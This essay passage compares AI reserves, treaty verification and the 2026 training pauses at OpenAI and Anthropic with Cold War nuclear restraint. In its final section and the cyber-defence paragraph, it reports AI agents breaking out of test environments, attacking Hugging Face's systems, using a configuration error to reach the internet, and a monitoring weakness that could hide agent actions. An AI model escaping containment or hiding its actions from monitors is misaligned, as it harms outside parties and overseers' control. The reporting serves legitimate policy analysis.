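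Preventive sabotage also works only if a rival notices the other side's progress in time. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers it possible that the first country with superintelligence would gain a weapon able to override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. A rival that noticed only then would be too late. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, judges that China would probably notice the American trend in time to respond if AI speeds up its own development over months or years. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could catch China unawares, but that would be surprising given how steady progress has been. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make the rivalry more stable.

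Safety research, like Swedish protective research, can also advance the capability it is meant to protect against. Anthropic has adopted a rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Research on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), security and safety is exempt. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that the company itself draws the line between safety work and capability work. FOA could also draw its own line, because its limit too depended on the purpose of the research.

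The line between defensive and offensive research can be thin in cyber-defence. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of its own sealed research systems, in order to strengthen them, and the agents succeeded in places. During this work OpenAI also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that would have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI reported the flaw, and Brotli's developers fixed it. A defender can often destroy the offensive value of a software flaw by publishing a fix, but FOA could do nothing comparable with what it learned about plutonium.

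### How fast an unused option decays

Three published figures allow a rough estimate of how quickly an unused AI reserve loses its value, though none of the sources contains that estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, a figure cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the gap at six to twelve months, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Gan assumes that a leading developer's total computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace of progress, so research capacity doubles once a year.

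If a state's chips and best model match the leader's today and it then adds nothing, after *t* months it has 2^(−t/6) of the leader's computing power and 2^(−t/12) of the leader's research capacity. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so the seven-month lag can approximate the lag of models that anyone can download.

| Months without investment | Computing power relative to the leader | Research capacity relative to the leader | Stored model against the best free one |
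|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 7 months ahead |
| 6 | 50% | 71% | 1 month ahead |
| 12 | 25% | 50% | 5 months behind |
| 24 | 6% | 25% | 17 months behind |

A frontier model held in reserve would thus be no better than a freely downloadable one after about seven months, or after a year if the gap is at the upper end of Amodei's range. A national model that starts more than seven months behind the frontier is no better than a free one even when it is new. It may still be worth having for a local language, for control over sensitive data or for what its builders learned.

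These numbers are uncertain. Gan's growth rate is a scenario assumption. Epoch's figure compares countries, and some Chinese models are not open. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their weights, in which case the free models would become outdated too. The chips would still have some value once there were too few to train a leading model, because the state could use them to run models that others had trained.

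Still, holding an AI option in reserve differs greatly from holding a nuclear one. The Swiss AAA spent about 68,000 francs in three years and kept papers that a foreign attaché still wanted in 1985. An AI reserve would have to double its computing power every six months to keep its position. Chips get cheaper, so spending would not have to grow as fast, but a parliament would still have to decide whether to fund the reserve at every budget.

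The decay is partly reversible, because followers learn from leaders. Gan models the follower's monthly progress as its own research plus δ(F − F_B), where F is the leader's capability, F_B the follower's, and δ the share of the gap that copying closes each month. He sets δ at about 0.106. At that rate, copying alone would halve the gap to a stationary leader in six and a half months but never fully close it. In his example, copying accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. A state that had let its models lapse could recover much of the lost ground this way if it still had chips and skilled staff.

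The Swedish and Swiss cases suggest that a government that would rather not decide about its AI reserve is pulled in two directions. If it does nothing, the reserve disappears within a year or two, so opponents could win by trimming a budget. But maintaining the reserve takes large and growing payments to companies and engineers, who would then have a strong interest in continuing. Swedish and Swiss ministers never faced a lobby of that size because they never built the expensive part of a weapons programme.

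### Pacing without a treaty

Nuclear inspectors know how much plutonium or uranium makes a weapon, but AI has no agreed equivalent and no treaty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) compares what two countries would gain from racing to superintelligence with what they would gain from a joint moratorium, depending on their capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain they are. It argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium, but lists the lack of ways to verify one among the practical obstacles.

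*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, each doing its own verification. Other countries could join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This is close to the NPT's exchange of renunciation for peaceful technology. The proposal also warns that some AI developments would make effective monitoring impossible, so a treaty might have to come before them. Sweden and Switzerland could wait for a treaty through the 1960s because plutonium was no easier to hide at the end of the decade than at the beginning.

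The most detailed scenario is Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited facilities.

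Gan asks how long such a pause could last. A country will accept it only if it has time to respond when the other cheats. In his example the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader who had stopped. Both sides keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme would go faster the later it began. A follower that began one in month 24 would need only 5.74 months to catch up. A shorter warning time requires more monitoring. After 18.9 months the warning time falls below about 6.9 months, and the monitoring then costs more than either side gains from the agreement.

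Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8. If both countries verifiably do the same safety research, it moves to month 25.5. Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months. Gan presents the numbers as an illustration based on assumed national payoffs. He also leaves out the danger that inspections create by revealing a country's facilities, which Iran now gives as a reason to keep inspectors away from its bombed sites.

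The 2015 agreement with Iran held breakout time at about a year by limiting centrifuges and uranium stocks. An AI agreement could similarly stop Gan's clock by limiting chips, but this would be much more expensive because the same chips serve paying customers. FOA's history also suggests that matched safety research would be harder to verify than it is in the model, where safety work and capability work are separate activities.

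Some proposals apply to companies within one country. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. In November he proposed principles for American legislation, which according to Mathur include compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators with employee-like access, limits on using AI to build better AI, and measures to control the pace. Regulators could block training as well as sales. Tech Trenches adds that Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next.

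The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that good management and moderate caution are enough. He also argues that Anthropic encourages others to race by competing for the lead in order to set an example. Swedish officers thought their country's restraint would impress nobody. Undén disagreed, and the Swedish record does not show which of them was right.

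### The training pauses of 2026

According to the newsletter ExoBrain, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures in February 2026, reasoning that the world would be less safe if careful developers paused while others continued. ExoBrain calls this argument reasonable, but says every company makes it when safety becomes commercially inconvenient. Anthropic and another company then delayed training anyway, for their own reasons.

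| Company | What it delayed | How long | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Stronger research environments, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | More evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Repairs after tests of its containment |
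| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security and alignment |

OpenAI's first pauses followed an incident in July, when its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company was also preparing for Astra, a model that might have critical hacking abilities. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and safety work moved to the strengthened systems first. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It gave no date for starting the largest run.

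In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October. In October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier that year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described such pauses, and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, as part of how the company paces development.

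Amodei said no incident prompted Anthropic's six-week delay. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. The delay equals between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead over China, as he estimates it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new run start. But it accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

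These cases show that a developer can stop for a few weeks and start again without evident damage to its position. The companies were also thinking about other developers. When OpenAI explained its tighter safety standards in August, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" about raising standards across the industry and preparing for similar advances at other developers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

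The two companies' pauses are much less useful as evidence about postponement by states. Each company already had a frontier model, was selling it and intended to train the next, so the pauses delayed carrying out a decision already made. In 1956 Erlander's party had not yet decided whether it wanted nuclear weapons, and the delay gave its members time to conclude that they did not. Neither company's statements suggest that its managers might decide against their next model.

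Waiting also did little to weaken Sweden against its main adversary, since the Soviet Union was far ahead whatever Sweden did. An AI company that waits can lose customers and staff to a rival that was level with it a month earlier. Its managers answer to investors, and nobody votes on whether it should wait. A company also cannot sign a treaty. To leave the NPT, Sweden would have to give three months' notice and state its reasons, while Anthropic could drop its promise to stop training by rewriting its own policy.
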